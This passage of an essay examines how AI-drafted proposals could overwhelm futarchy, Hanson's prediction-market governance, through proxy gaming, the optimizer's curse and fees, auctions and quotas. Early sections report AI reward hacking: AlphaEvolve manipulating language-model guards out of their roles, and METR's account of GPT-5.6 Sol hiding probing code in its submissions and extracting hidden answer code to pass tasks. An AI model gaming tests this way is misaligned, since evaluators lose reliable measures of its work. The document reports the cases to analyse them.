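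In a logic puzzle with a top prize of $110, cheap language models played guards who lied or told the truth according to set rules. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won the full prize every time, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards couldn't reliably follow convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then tried to trick the guards into abandoning their assigned roles, which eventually earned the full $110.

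The puzzle is the closest of these cases to private screening because the score depended on how language models read a text. Wording in a draft law could likewise raise a forecasting model's estimate without changing what the law does. If traders use similar models to read proposals, the same wording could also raise P.

A score can also fail without any exploitation. For a competition problem about covering an n-by-n grid with tiles, Georgiev and colleagues asked for a method that works for every n but scored it only when n was a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best solution for every perfect square, but its method gave inconsistent results for other values of n. Similarly, if a country's agencies measured welfare only in its large cities, a search for high-scoring policies would find ones that work well there but inconsistently in the countryside.

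### When nobody marks the cheating

Mathematicians can inspect a suspicious solution, see what went wrong and repair the scoring program. A June 2026 report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, indicates how much a score can depend on this kind of inspection (METR, 2026). METR was trying to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

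METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one software task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

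METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual practice, and at over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the high rate isn't due to the model alone.

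Futarchy has no routine check like METR's for whether a success is genuine. The courts or the veto market would have to catch a law that raises M by exploiting how agencies measure it.

METR's examples also limit how far the 2022 formula can be trusted today. Gao and colleagues wrote that their models weren't powerful enough to actively manipulate a proxy, but that later systems might be, and that their results could then no longer hold.

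### Searching for policies directly

A few researchers have used AI to search for economic rules. The best known example is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues published in 2022. Simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income, and an AI planner sets their tax rates. The workers learn by trial and error to increase their own utility, while the planner learns to increase a measure of social welfare, such as equality multiplied by productivity. Chen and colleagues describe such set-ups as learning a policy for an environment's designer alongside the policies of the agents in it.

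The planner's taxes scored better than a leading formula from tax economics, even though the workers learned to avoid some of the tax by alternating between high and low incomes. But the score, equality multiplied by productivity, depended only on income. The workers' utility also fell with effort, so a tax that got everyone to work much harder could raise the score and leave them worse off. This omission was easy to see because the researchers had written the workers' utility functions themselves.

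In "Democratic AI", which Raphael Koster and colleagues also published in 2022, the score was a vote. Groups of people played an online game in which each player received some money, kept part of it and put the rest into a shared investment. The investment grew, and a rule set each player's share of the proceeds. An AI system searched for the rule that would win the most votes, practising on simulated players that imitated real ones. In new games with people, a majority preferred its rule to rules that humans had designed. The AI's rule partly made up for unequal starting amounts and gave less to players who contributed little of what they had.

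A vote by the people who live under a rule is probably closer to true welfare than any metric in the other experiments, but it is still incomplete. A majority vote doesn't measure how much the minority loses, and the players had to judge only a short game. The rule also couldn't affect anyone who wasn't playing, whereas most laws affect people who have no vote, including those not yet born.

A more recent simulation by Chen and colleagues, which used language models, is also a small policy search, because the researchers tuned the market's rules as well as its traders. In some runs, versions of Anthropic's Claude read the news and traded for imaginary clients. Tuning the rules together raised the market's overall performance by 79% compared with tuning each separately. The interaction the researchers had predicted didn't appear, and the gain came from a different one. Their market had only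 four functions to tune, far fewer than a tax code.

The overall score in that simulation didn't show who benefited from the market. Rewarding new evidence instead of every report made the market's settlements more accurate, but it also increased the advantage of a better AI agent. Under this rule, clients of the stronger Claude model earned 12.5 more per episode than clients of the weaker one, compared with 2.9 more when every report earned a payment. In their general framework, Chen and colleagues address this by choosing the rule with the highest overall score among those that keep everyone's outcome above some minimum. Hanson's basic rule has no such condition, so representatives would have to add one to the metric or the constitution.

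### Feedback that takes years

These searches worked because the score came quickly and the researchers could repeat the experiment. The AI Economist's planner could rerun its simulated economy from the same starting point with different taxes. A country can't do this, because it adopts each law once, in circumstances that never recur. Real people might also respond in ways that the simulation doesn't allow, such as emigrating, hiding their income or voting out the government.

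Private screening avoids the wait by scoring drafts with a forecast, but the search depends entirely on how good the forecast is. Market prices are the quickest available way to correct the forecast, but they are still slow. With one three-day market at a time, MetaDAO could price at most about 120 proposals a year, while a proposer could score that many drafts in two minutes.

Fresh feedback helps. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, if developers spread a fixed amount of reinforcement learning over k rounds and train a new proxy on new labels in each, the final gold score rises in proportion to the logarithm of k. This doesn't remove the part of the error that comes from ordinary noise. In a futarchy, new prices would serve as the new labels, correcting errors in the forecaster's model of the traders but not the traders' own errors about M.

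What prices indicate also changes as people adapt. Chen and colleagues mention research in which GPT-4 could predict stock returns from company news, but the returns became less predictable as more people adopted language models. A forecaster that found a pattern in the traders' mistakes might lose its advantage once traders noticed the pattern. They are less likely to notice a mistake about M, since the agencies' figures arrive late and don't isolate the effect of one law.

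This matters less for policies with quick and measurable effects. A city can try a new parking charge in some districts and compare them with others after a month, which gives the forecaster and the traders results to learn from. A pension reform may take ten years to show any effect. In that time, a system that takes three hours per search could complete about 29,000 searches, all guided by forecasts that no result had yet corrected.

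## What a flood of proposals does to the market's scrutiny

Each of those searches could produce a proposal that traders would have to price. Faster drafting doesn't give traders more time to read or more money to risk, so a flood of proposals could widen the gap between the market estimate, P, and a proposal's actual effect on the metric, M. Hanson warns in *Futarchy Details* that if people make too many proposals too often, speculators won't be able to attend to them all, and a bad one might slip through.

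Even perfect prices would leave out the cost of monitoring proposals. Hanson's original paper points out that people have to keep watching for proposals that might threaten their interests. They have already spent this effort by the time a proposal passes or fails, so it lowers the adopt and reject prices equally and has no effect on P. Suppose each proposal takes up 1,000 hours of people's time, at $50 an hour. Then 10,000 proposals cost $500 million, whether or not they pass, and no P reflects any of it.

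### Limited attention and money

Stock markets offer some evidence of what happens when traders have too much to read. A firm's share price should adjust at once when its earnings surprise investors. *Driven to Distraction* (Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, 2007) compared days when few other firms announced earnings with days when many did. Around the announcement, firms with the best surprises outperformed firms with the worst by 7.07 percentage points on the quietest days, but by only 5.67 on the busiest. Over the next 60 days, the gap grew by another 2.81 points after quiet days and 7.41 after busy ones, so more than half of the adjustment after a busy day came late. MetaDAO's markets close after three days, so their decisions would be based on the early price.

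However, when traders react slowly, a price stays near where it started. In a futarchy, that would keep P near zero for both good and bad proposals, so neither would reach the adoption margin. Distraction alone would therefore mostly block good proposals. A bad one passes only if something else raises its price, such as random noise or a proposer who buys in the adopt market.

A market may not need much attention if nobody is trying to push the price. Hanson's original paper mentions play-money websites where a handful of traders make tiny bets every few weeks and usually pool what they know. He would also subsidise trading, by roughly a third of the value that proposals add on average. But if a flood of proposals lowers that average, the subsidy for each market falls too.

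Money matters more when a proposer does push the price. In an example from *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post by distbit, someone asks an organisation for $1 million for consulting work it doesn't need. The organisation's token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed, and it trades at $1.00 in the reject market. The adoption margin is 2%, so the proposer has to hold the adopt price at $1.02 by buying from everyone who wants to sell, overpaying by $0.04 per token. She profits unless others sell her at least 25 million tokens.

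Suppose traders can sell 60 million tokens in total. If two such proposals are open, traders can sell 30 million in each market and make both unprofitable. If ten are open, they can sell only 6 million in each, and every proposer pays $240,000 to get $1 million. Overpriced tokens should attract more sellers, including people who don't own any and sell short. But sellers lose money if the proposal turns out to be better than it looks, which limits how much they will risk.

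### How many bad proposals pass

Suppose people submit 10,000 proposals, of which 1% are good and the rest are worthless. If the market passes 80% of the good ones and 2% of the worthless ones, it passes 80 good proposals and 198 worthless ones, so only 29% of the new laws are good.

Volume alone doesn't change this ratio. With 100,000 proposals, 800 good ones and 1,980 worthless ones pass. The larger volume might even be welcome. Suppose a good law raises M by 3 points and a worthless one lowers it by 0.5 because it costs something to carry out. With 10,000 proposals, the 198 worthless laws then cancel the gains from 33 of the 80 good ones. That still leaves a net gain, and ten times as many proposals bring ten times that gain.

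But the share of good proposals will probably fall as drafting gets easier, because people can submit ideas they once wouldn't have bothered to write up. If the share falls to 0.1%, the market passes 8 good proposals and about 200 worthless ones, and M falls overall. Private screening could raise the share of good proposals if the proposer's forecasts are accurate. But a proposer who submits only drafts with a high predicted P will also select worthless ones that traders are unusually likely to pass, so the 2% pass rate for worthless proposals could rise too.

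It would also rise if traders had less time for each proposal. The two pass rates fit an adoption margin of 2 points and random price noise with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If the noise comes from traders' independent errors, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of traders who study a proposal. Four times as many proposals for the same traders would then double the noise, as the fourth row of the table shows. In the fifth row, the country raises the margin to 4.5 points to bring the pass rate for worthless proposals back to 2%, but only 27% of the good ones pass.

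| Proposals | Share that are good | Noise and margin | Good ones passed | Worthless ones passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1% | Original | 80 | 198 |
| 100,000 | 1% | Original | 800 | 1,980 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | Original | 8 | 200 |
| 40,000 | 1% | Noise doubled | 265 | 6,000 |
| 40,000 | 1% | Noise doubled, margin 4.5 | 108 | 792 |

In both of the last two rows, the new laws lower M overall.

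### The optimizer's curse

In the first row, the 278 approved proposals have an average P of about 2.7 points but raise M by only 0.5 points on average. This gap arises because proposals with positive noise are more likely to pass, even though the noise averages zero for every proposal. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for anyone who ranks options by estimated value and picks the highest. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too high.

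*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the proof in two steps. First, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which is right on average. Second, the best option's true value is at least as high as the chosen option's true value. So, on average, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and usually higher when estimates are noisy.

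If the options are all equally good, the overestimate averages m(n) standard deviations of the noise, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws: 0.85 with three options, 1.54 with ten and 3.85 with 10,000. The overestimate shrinks as the options differ more, but only slowly. In Smith and Winkler's example of three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time. They originally put the average overestimate at 0.22 standard deviations, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised it to 0.54 because of an error in the original simulation.

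The curse is smaller when all the options share the same errors, because those errors don't affect which option wins. If traders are too optimistic about the economy in general, the adopt and reject prices both rise and P barely changes. But optimism about one kind of proposal, such as merging government agencies, doesn't cancel out.

Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates sceptically, by combining each one with what the chooser knew beforehand. In the example with 10,000 proposals, traders who know that only 1% are good should suspect that a proposal that looks worth 2 points is worthless. They should value a proposal at 2 points only if their own analysis puts it at about 3.6. The market would then pass about 30 good proposals and four worthless ones, a much better set of laws than in the first row of the table.

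But scepticism doesn't restore the lost scrutiny. With 40,000 proposals and twice the noise, a proposal would pass only if the analysis put it at more than 10 points, and the market would probably pass none of the 400 good ones. If traders are careful, a flood mostly causes good laws to fail. Hanson's worry that bad laws will pass applies more when traders don't notice that the average proposal has got worse.

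Traders have a financial reason to notice that approved laws achieve a fifth of what their prices implied, since overpaying in the adopt market loses money. But the agencies report only the level of M, so finding out could take years.

A 2025 futarchy trial had quicker feedback. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the crypto organisation asked 430 people to forecast, using play money, how much each of 22 projects would add to deposits on its network within 84 days. The five projects with the highest forecasts each received a grant. Their forecasts totalled about $239 million, but a commenter put the actual gain at about $31 million. The project with the highest forecast, $59 million, added nothing.

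Selection can explain only part of this error, because forecasts were too high for all the projects, not only the winners. Optimism suggests that traders had nothing to lose from inflated predictions and that some may have wanted to influence the grants. The market did better at ranking projects than at forecasting amounts. Its picks gained about $32.5 million more than those of a grants council, though one project accounted for most of the difference. Forecasters made 5,898 trades, or about 270 per project. The same number of trades spread over 10,000 projects would average less than one per project.

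### Proposals that look better than they are

A proposer can also design a proposal to raise P without making the proposal more valuable. One way is to submit it while something important about it is still undecided. In distbit's example, someone asks an organisation for $600,000 to run a growth campaign that may include joint marketing with a major exchange. There is a 20% chance that the exchange agrees, in which case the campaign is worth $1.2 million to token holders. Otherwise it is worth $100,000. On average it is worth $320,000, so the organisation should expect to lose $280,000.

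Suppose a gain or loss of $300,000 moves the token price by 1%. If the organisation were certain to run the campaign, the token would trade at about $0.99, against $1.00 in the reject market. But traders in the adopt market get their money back if the proposal fails. If they expect it to pass only once the exchange has agreed, they need to consider only that case, in which the campaign nets $600,000 and the token is worth $1.02. The campaign then reaches the 2% margin without anyone propping up the price.

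distbit admits to simplifying here, because the campaign would sometimes pass without the exchange and traders would allow for that. This matters a lot in the example. If the campaign also passed in one in ten of the cases without the exchange, the adopt price would be only about $1.01, which is below the margin. And if traders correctly judge when such campaigns pass, the ones that do are worth their cost on average. The organisation should expect to lose $280,000 if the campaign passes while the exchange is still undecided.

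In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson argues that the underlying problem is rare. He would keep the decision window short and pay traders more just before it opens, so that any news comes out first. That should help with the campaign unless the proposer can delay the exchange's answer. Hanson would also reject at random about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass, since this does less harm than adopting proposals at random. But he says this corrects only the reject price, and in the campaign example the distortion is in the adopt price.

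A proposer can also raise P by being vague. In a second example, a proposer wants $750,000 for a package to improve trading in the organisation's token, and says that the partners and terms must stay confidential until the proposal passes. The package is worth $150,000. The proposer holds the adopt price at $1.02, and a sceptical trader considers selling the proposer a million tokens. The trader would make $26,000 if the package is as bad as it looks, but lose $60,000 if the secret terms are excellent. The trader thinks there is a 40% chance that they are, so expects to lose $8,400 by selling and stays out of the market.

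This works only while enough vague proposals turn out to be good. With these payoffs, the trader would sell if she thought the chance of excellent terms was below about 30%. If AI systems produced large numbers of vague and worthless proposals, traders would probably start selling fairly soon. The organisation would then be safer, but proposers with a legitimate reason for secrecy would find it harder to get anything approved.

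Hanson recognises that an unclear proposal may be a sincere but sloppy attempt to help, or an attempt to slip in something that would otherwise fail. He would treat proposals like contracts, which can specify how to resolve ambiguities. This helps with unclear wording, but a clearly worded proposal can still fail to name the partner. distbit would have reviewers reject underspecified proposals before trading starts.

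### What an approval reveals

A commenter replying to distbit's post argues that such attacks may be more of a problem in theory than in practice, because traders would also price in the precedent. If someone can extract 2% of an organisation's value once, others can presumably do it again, so the token should lose much more than 2% if the proposal passes. The commenter mentions a man who asked Kleros, another crypto organisation, to hire him at an above-market rate when it had no vacancies. The direct cost might have been 1–2% of the token's value, but the commenter would have valued the token 5–10% lower if the proposal had passed.

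distbit replies that each proposal faces the same margin, so passing a bad one doesn't make the next any easier to pass. The commenter answers that it would still be evidence that the organisation approves bad proposals, and might encourage people to submit more of them. distbit accepts that this can protect the organisation, but only if the weakness persists. The protection also relies on traders reading information into the approval itself, which is what makes the undecided campaign look attractive. Measures that stop one would weaken the other.

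The precedent seems most useful against proposals that traders recognise as bad, like the request to Kleros. It does little against the vague package, because the trader who stays out isn't sure it is bad. In a flood, approval may also be less likely to encourage new attempts. As distbit notes, if submitting a proposal costs almost nothing, attackers should already be submitting anything that might pass.

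### AI traders

Traders can use AI too, which I think largely answers the worry about attention for ordinary misjudged proposals. If a system can study one proposal for $10, it can study 10,000 for $100,000, and the number of proposals per trader no longer matters much. AI traders could also track how many past proposals were worthless, which would help them avoid the optimizer's curse better than people who forget.

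Scrutiny by AI traders works less well if they make the same mistakes. With independent errors, the average of 100 forecasts has a tenth of the noise of a single one. If the errors of any two systems have a correlation of 0.5, the average has over 70% of the noise of a single forecast, however many systems trade. Systems built on a few similar language models might well have errors this correlated, and a proposer who screens drafts with one of those models would select for the shared errors.

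AI traders also can't read information that doesn't exist yet or that a proposer keeps secret. They could estimate the chance that the exchange agrees to the marketing deal, but they couldn't know the answer until the exchange decided. They would also need money to trade with. A system that judges the $1 million consulting proposal to be worthless has to sell enough tokens to lower the price, and its owner bears the loss if that judgment is wrong.

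Better trading doesn't fix an incomplete metric, and it can make the results worse. In the earlier pool of drafts, each extra point of M takes away enough of people's free time to lower true welfare, V, by half a point. If the market estimate has a correlation of 0.5 with the effect on M, the best-looking of 10,000 drafts raises M by 1.93 points and lowers V by 0.96. If AI traders make the prices perfect, the best-looking draft raises M by 3.85 points and lowers V by 1.93, which is twice the harm.

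An AI trader might well notice that a law would use up people's free time. It couldn't profit from this in the adopt market, but it could in Hanson's veto market. AI traders could therefore make the veto more useful by finding flaws in the metric that people had missed. But the representatives can debate only a limited number of changes to the metric each year.

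## Rationing proposals by fee, auction or quota

Rationing is any rule that limits how many proposals reach the market, so that traders and representatives can keep up. Until recently, the work of writing a proposal helped limit the number, because someone who needed a month to draft a pension reform would start only if she took the idea seriously. Chen and colleagues cite a study of an online labour market where generative AI has made written applications a weaker signal, presumably because a polished application no longer shows that the applicant made an effort. A futarchy could use a fee, an auction, a deposit or a quota to replace the limit that drafting effort once set.

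### Who pays a $100,000 fee

Under Hanson's illustrative rule, a proposal costs $100,000 to submit, and the proposer receives $1 million if it passes. Someone with nothing else to gain therefore submits only if she thinks her proposal has more than a 10% chance of passing. In the earlier example of 10,000 proposals, 1% were good, and the market passed 80% of the good ones and 2% of the worthless ones. If proposers know which kind they have, this fee deters all 9,900 worthless proposals and none of the good ones.

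If proposers can't tell whether their own proposals are good, each proposal has a 2.8% chance of passing, and the fee deters everyone, including the people with the 100 good proposals. AI forecasts could therefore make a fee work better, because more proposers would know whether their idea was worth the fee.

The fee works less well on people with a private interest. If the proposer also gains B when her proposal passes, she submits when her chance of approval is above:

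fee / (10 × fee + B)

With a private gain of $9 million, the break-even chance of passing is 0.1 / (1 + 9), or 1%. If an otherwise worthless proposal has a 2% chance of passing, anyone who would gain more than $4 million from it can expect to profit by submitting it. When proposals are unlikely to pass, the fee therefore deters people who only hope to do some good, but not those who hope to profit.

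Raising the fee to $1 million would discourage more worthless proposals, because the private gain that justifies submitting one would rise from $4 million to $40 million. A proposer without a private interest would still need a 10% chance, because the refund grows with the fee. Few people could pay $1 million themselves, a problem Gelman worried about even with the smaller fee, but an investor might pay it in return for a share of the refund.

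The refund would then be $10 million, however small the improvement, so proposers could collect more by splitting up their plans. If the adoption margin is 1 point, someone with a 10-point reform could submit it as five proposals worth 2 points each and collect five refunds. Traders would have five proposals to read instead of one, so the refund would partly defeat the purpose of the fee.

A reply in *Votes as buy orders*, a forum thread about combining token voting with futarchy, suggests a fee of 1% of the funds that a proposal would distribute. Someone asking for $1 million would pay $10,000. Proposers who could keep all the money would need at least a 1% chance of success to break even, whatever the amount. The fee reflects private gain only if the gain is a payment from the organisation. The card company in the fuel subsidy example asks for no grant, only for the exclusive right to distribute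 money that households would receive anyway.

The same reply suggests using bets to filter proposals. Anyone could bet, at a probability above 95%, that a proposal will fail, and the proposal would go to a vote only after someone had taken the other side of every open bet. Suppose sceptics stake $1.9 million at about 95%. Supporters then have to put up $100,000, which they lose if the proposal fails. A proposer with a 1% chance of success and $9 million to gain would expect to lose $80,000 on the bets and gain $90,000 from the proposal, so she would go ahead. She would give up if the supporters' stake rose above about $112,500. Sceptics would have a reason to keep betting until it did, because they expect to profit from her.

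This makes it expensive to submit proposals that are unlikely to pass, even for people with a lot to gain. But the bets don't measure whether a proposal should pass. Nobody would bet against a reform that is certain to pass, even if it had a harmful clause attached.

### Letting traders lower the fee

Hanson's conservative starting rules could include a very high proposal fee, which traders would then lower through the markets. If the basic rule required $10 million for each proposal, someone could pay that to propose a new set of rules with a $10,000 fee. Traders would approve it if they expected the additional laws to raise national welfare on average. If the lower fee caused a flood of proposals, another proposal under the basic rule could cancel it.

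This has an advantage over judging proposals one at a time, where P leaves out the time people spend watching them. When the market decides whether to lower the fee, people have not yet spent that time and will spend it only if the fee falls. If traders expect 10,000 more proposals at the earlier cost of $50,000 each, the adopt price should be lower by the equivalent of $500 million, provided M counts people's time.

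But traders would choose the fee that is best for M. In the earlier free-time example, a larger pool of drafts raises M and lowers true welfare, V. Even traders who understood this perfectly would trade in favor of a lower fee and more proposals. So although the method would set a sensible fee if the metric were good, it would set the fee too low if the metric were bad, which is when a high fee would be most useful.

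### Slots at auction

Hanson's auction might offer one proposal slot a week or one a day. With weekly slots, traders would have 52 proposals a year to study, however many drafts people produced. The auction requires a metric that the organisation can convert into money.

Suppose a point of M is worth $1 million to the organisation, which pays authors a third of the estimated value of each approved proposal. Three people want this week's slot, and all are confident that their proposals would pass.

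| Proposal | Market estimate (P) | Actual effect on M | Private gain | Highest worthwhile bid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New pricing plan | 3 | 3 | none | $1.0 million |
| Merger of departments | 9 | 1 | none | $3.0 million |
| Consulting contract | 2 | 2 | $5 million | $5.7 million |

The consulting contract wins the auction. Without that bid, the merger would win, because traders overestimate it and its author would collect $3 million for a plan worth $1 million. The pricing plan is the best of the three for the organisation, but its author can afford to bid the least.

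If the payment is a third of the estimated gain, a dollar of private gain counts as much in the auction as three dollars of estimated gain for the organisation. This matters less when the stakes are high. In a country where a point of M corresponds to $10 billion a year, the payment for a single point would be over $3 billion. Most private gains would be small by comparison, so the auction would rank proposals mainly by P. The payments would be very large, but competition among bidders should return much of the money to the treasury.

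Paying proposers a share of P also rewards overestimates. In the example of 10,000 proposals, the 278 that passed had an average P of about 2.7 points but raised M by an average of only 0.5. A third of P is 0.9 points, so the payments would be worth more than everything the proposals added. Nearly two-thirds of the money would go to worthless proposals. Traders who allow for the optimizer's curse would correct most of this by lowering P to the right level on average. But they can't allow for errors they don't know they share, and a proposer who searched for such errors would be paid a third of whatever they added to P.

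The organisation could wait until the agencies publish M and pay the proposer a third of the amount by which it exceeds the old reject price. If the reject price was accurate, the merger's author would get a third of 1 point on average instead of a third of 9. However, M also changes for reasons unrelated to the proposal. If the rule also charged proposers when M fell short, the author of a good plan could owe money after a recession, and if it didn't, the author of a useless plan could profit from a boom. Either way, proposers would gain by pushing the reject price down.

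Auctioned slots can also protect bad laws. Suppose an earlier proposal gave someone a contract worth $36 million that lowers M by 9 points. Repealing it would earn a proposer about $3 million, so the contract holder can outbid her by paying slightly more and then submit something harmless. The holder could do this about 12 times before spending more than the contract is worth. That would delay the repeal by nearly three months if slots were weekly, but by less than two weeks if they were daily. More frequent slots make blocking more expensive but give traders more proposals to read.

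### Deposits, stakes and one proposal a week

A deposit costs very little if the proposer always gets it back. At an interest rate of 5% a year, locking up $1 million for a three-day market costs about $400. To deter anyone, the organisation has to keep some deposits and decide which ones to return.

Cosmos Hub, a blockchain, requires a minimum initial deposit for proposals. A plan for ENS, an organisation that manages readable names for Ethereum accounts, is more detailed about when the proposer loses the money. *Adding ProposalBond to ENS Governor to make proposing more accessible*, by steward.estmcmxci.eth, explains that ENS had a high threshold for making proposals, and that the software developer Agora wanted to lower it substantially for people who posted a bond, initially 1,000 ENS tokens. Voters would be able to choose "for", "against" or "against with penalty", and the proposer would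 lose the bond only if the proposal failed and most of its opponents chose the penalty.

Suppose 40% vote for a proposal, 35% against and 25% against with penalty. The proposal fails, but the proposer gets her bond back. If 20% had voted against and 40% against with penalty, she would have lost it. The rule separates honest failures from proposals that voters consider an abuse. ENS members approved the plan.

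A market has no penalty vote, but it could use P for the same purpose, for example by keeping the deposit if P is below −2 points. That would punish obvious attempts to take money from the organisation, but it would do nothing about many worthless proposals with P near zero, because their proposers would always get their deposits back.

Keeping the deposit whenever a proposal fails would stop the flood of proposals, but without a reward for success it would be worse than Hanson's fee at separating proposers by motive. A proposer with no private interest could only lose money, even with a 90% chance of passing, but one who stood to gain $9 million would still submit a proposal with just over a 1% chance of passing.

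Some accounts put MetaDAO's stake requirement for proposals at 200,000 META, about 2% of the supply, and describe it as a measure against spam. In its discussion of locked tokens, MetaDAO's own filing states that the organisation offers neither staking nor staking rewards, and it describes no way of locking tokens for additional rights. The filing may mean only staking that earns an income, so a stake on proposals could still exist, but the exact requirement is uncertain.

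A stake of any size is a weak safeguard against a self-interested proposer. Someone who owns 2% of an organisation and takes $1 million from it loses only $20,000 through her own tokens. MetaDAO can also ration proposals more directly. According to the filing, a group of keyholders can remove or cancel proposals with three signatures when the usual process can't execute them. MetaDAO plans to abolish these powers eventually.

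Quotas limit how often someone can propose. Under API3's *Working with Proposals*, members of that crypto organisation can make a proposal only if they hold at least 0.1% of the tokens in its staking pool and have not made one in the last seven days. These rules limit each member but not the total number of proposals. At most 1,000 members can meet the token requirement at once, which still allows up to 52,000 proposals a year.

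The weekly limit would have little effect without the token requirement, because one person can open any number of accounts. Under the requirement, someone who holds 1% of the pool can split her tokens between ten accounts and make at most ten proposals a week. AI makes the problem of multiple accounts harder. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that on new marketplaces for AI agents, entry is cheap, verification is limited and people can replicate agents. A quota of one proposal per agent would therefore have almost no effect. However, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents both to cause congestion and to lower the cost of verifying identities. If they are right, quotas per person could become easier to enforce.

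### Limits elsewhere

Research funders and conferences have faced similar surges in submissions. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that it would accept at most six applications a year from each lead investigator. Some investigators had submitted more than 40 in a single round, possibly with help from AI tools. The agency said that few people averaged more than six a year, so the cap would leave most applicants unaffected.

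For 2026, the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI charged a fee of $100 for each paper, but waived it if none of the authors had another paper under submission. This puts the cost on prolific authors and keeps single submissions free, which would suit a futarchy that wanted to hear from ordinary citizens. But $100 is little for a research group, and ten co-authors splitting the fee would pay only $10 each.

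Neither rule is strong evidence about what a futarchy should expect. A cap of six almost guarantees fewer applications from someone who used to send 40, but that doesn't show whether the agency then funds better research, which matters more. A fall in the number of papers also wouldn't show whether authors had dropped their weakest ones.

Matching platforms, such as websites for finding work, provide better evidence. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets that use language models, cites a 2021 paper by Arnosti and colleagues, which shows that too many applications destroy welfare on such platforms and that limiting or redirecting them restores it. One reason is that employers waste time on applicants who have already taken another job. Traders in a futarchy could similarly waste time on proposals that a newly passed law had made pointless. But limiting proposals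 has a drawback that limiting job applications doesn't. A good policy may never be developed unless someone expects to be able to propose it, whereas workers exist whether or not they apply.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* also cites a simulated marketplace for AI agents in which well-meant interventions sometimes made performance worse. Chen and colleagues mention that real marketplaces for AI agents already have rules on registration, rate limits and failed deals. They also cite Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), by Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, an experiment in which AI agents traded books on behalf of Anthropic employees after a five-minute chat with each employee. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

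An agent's ranking of books matched its owner's on 61% of pairs, when guessing would match on 50%. This suggests a difficulty with rate limits, though it doesn't measure their effects. If a citizen's AI system could submit only one of its drafts each year, it might often choose one she liked less than another.

### One submission from 10,000 drafts

The main objection to all of these limits is that they restrict submissions but not private search. A proposer who can submit only once can still screen 10,000 drafts privately. If her forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 with the market's own estimates, her submission has an expected P of 0.8 × m(10,000) = 0.8 × 3.85 = 3.08 standard deviations above the mean. Without private screening, the market would need between 500 and 600 submissions to select a proposal with the same expected P.

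A limit of ten submissions hardly restricts her. If she submits her ten best drafts and the market picks the one with the highest P, that P averages about 3.7, compared with 3.85 if traders had priced all 10,000. The limit saves traders nearly all of the work and loses very little of the gain in P, which is a strong argument for a cap if the main concern is traders' attention.

Even when submissions are rationed, each submitted draft can be as extreme as before, because proposers can screen many drafts before submitting one. In the earlier example, the highest-scoring of 10,000 drafts is almost certain to contain a harmful loophole. If a proposer's forecast can recognise high-scoring drafts, it will rank one with such a loophole first, and she will submit that one. An auction widens the search. If 1,000 people each screen 10,000 drafts, the highest bid will tend to come from whoever found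 the highest P among all ten million.

A very tight limit can make loopholes more dangerous, because the danger is greatest when only one draft can win. Suppose 10,000 drafts that don't conflict include ten loopholes. If there is only one slot, a loophole takes it. With 365 slots, the loopholes take ten and leave 355 for honest drafts worth about 2.2 points each.

A limit does help if the metric's error also affects ordinary drafts. In the free-time example, passing every draft with a positive M from a pool of 10,000 lowered V by about 2,000 points. With 52 slots a year, the 52 drafts with the highest M would lower V by about 1.45 points each, or about 75 points in total. Each of these laws would do more harm than the average law passed without a limit, but far fewer would pass, and there would be more time to change the metric.

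### Declaring how many drafts there were

If the problem is search, a country could try to limit search. The mildest rule would require proposers to declare how many drafts they had tried. Traders could then be more sceptical about the best of 10,000 drafts than about a proposer's only draft.

The number of drafts a proposer screened often gives traders no extra information. Suppose drafts' effects on M have a standard deviation of 1 point, and so do traders' errors. If traders analyse a draft and it looks worth 4 points, their best guess should be that it is worth 2, whether it was the author's only draft or one of 10,000. A proposer who screens 10,000 drafts is more likely to find one that looks this good, since about 23 of them will on average, but traders can already see that she has found one.

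The number does help when traders don't know what kind of pool a draft came from. If they learned how far to trust a good impression by reading human proposals, they need to know that an AI system wrote this one and revised it through 50 rounds. A description of that process would be more useful than a count. A count would also help traders judge supporting evidence. If someone tests her plan in 100 simulated economies and presents only the best result, traders need to know about the other 99.

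A government could also charge proposers for each draft they search through, which would directly reduce how far they search, unlike a submission fee. If a point of M is worth $1 million, P has a standard deviation of 1 point, and a proposer earns a third of P, each extra standard deviation of P is worth about $333,000 to her. If her forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 with P and the charge is $100 per draft, she would do best to stop at about 800 drafts.

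A fee or quota on drafts would work only if the proposer truthfully reported how many she had tried. She could generate and score each one in about a second on a computer that inspectors can't see, and they couldn't tell from the winning text whether it was her only attempt. The government could require everyone to use an official drafting service that kept a record, but a proposer could generate and score drafts elsewhere, then type the finished text into the service as her first draft.

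Even honest declarations might not show how much searching took place. It is unclear whether a plan with 500 different tax thresholds counts as one draft or 500. Many people can also split the search among themselves. If 10,000 citizens each write one draft, check its forecast and submit it only if the score is exceptionally high, each can truthfully declare one draft. The market then receives the same few drafts as it would if a single proposer had screened all 10,000.

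### A lottery among the better drafts

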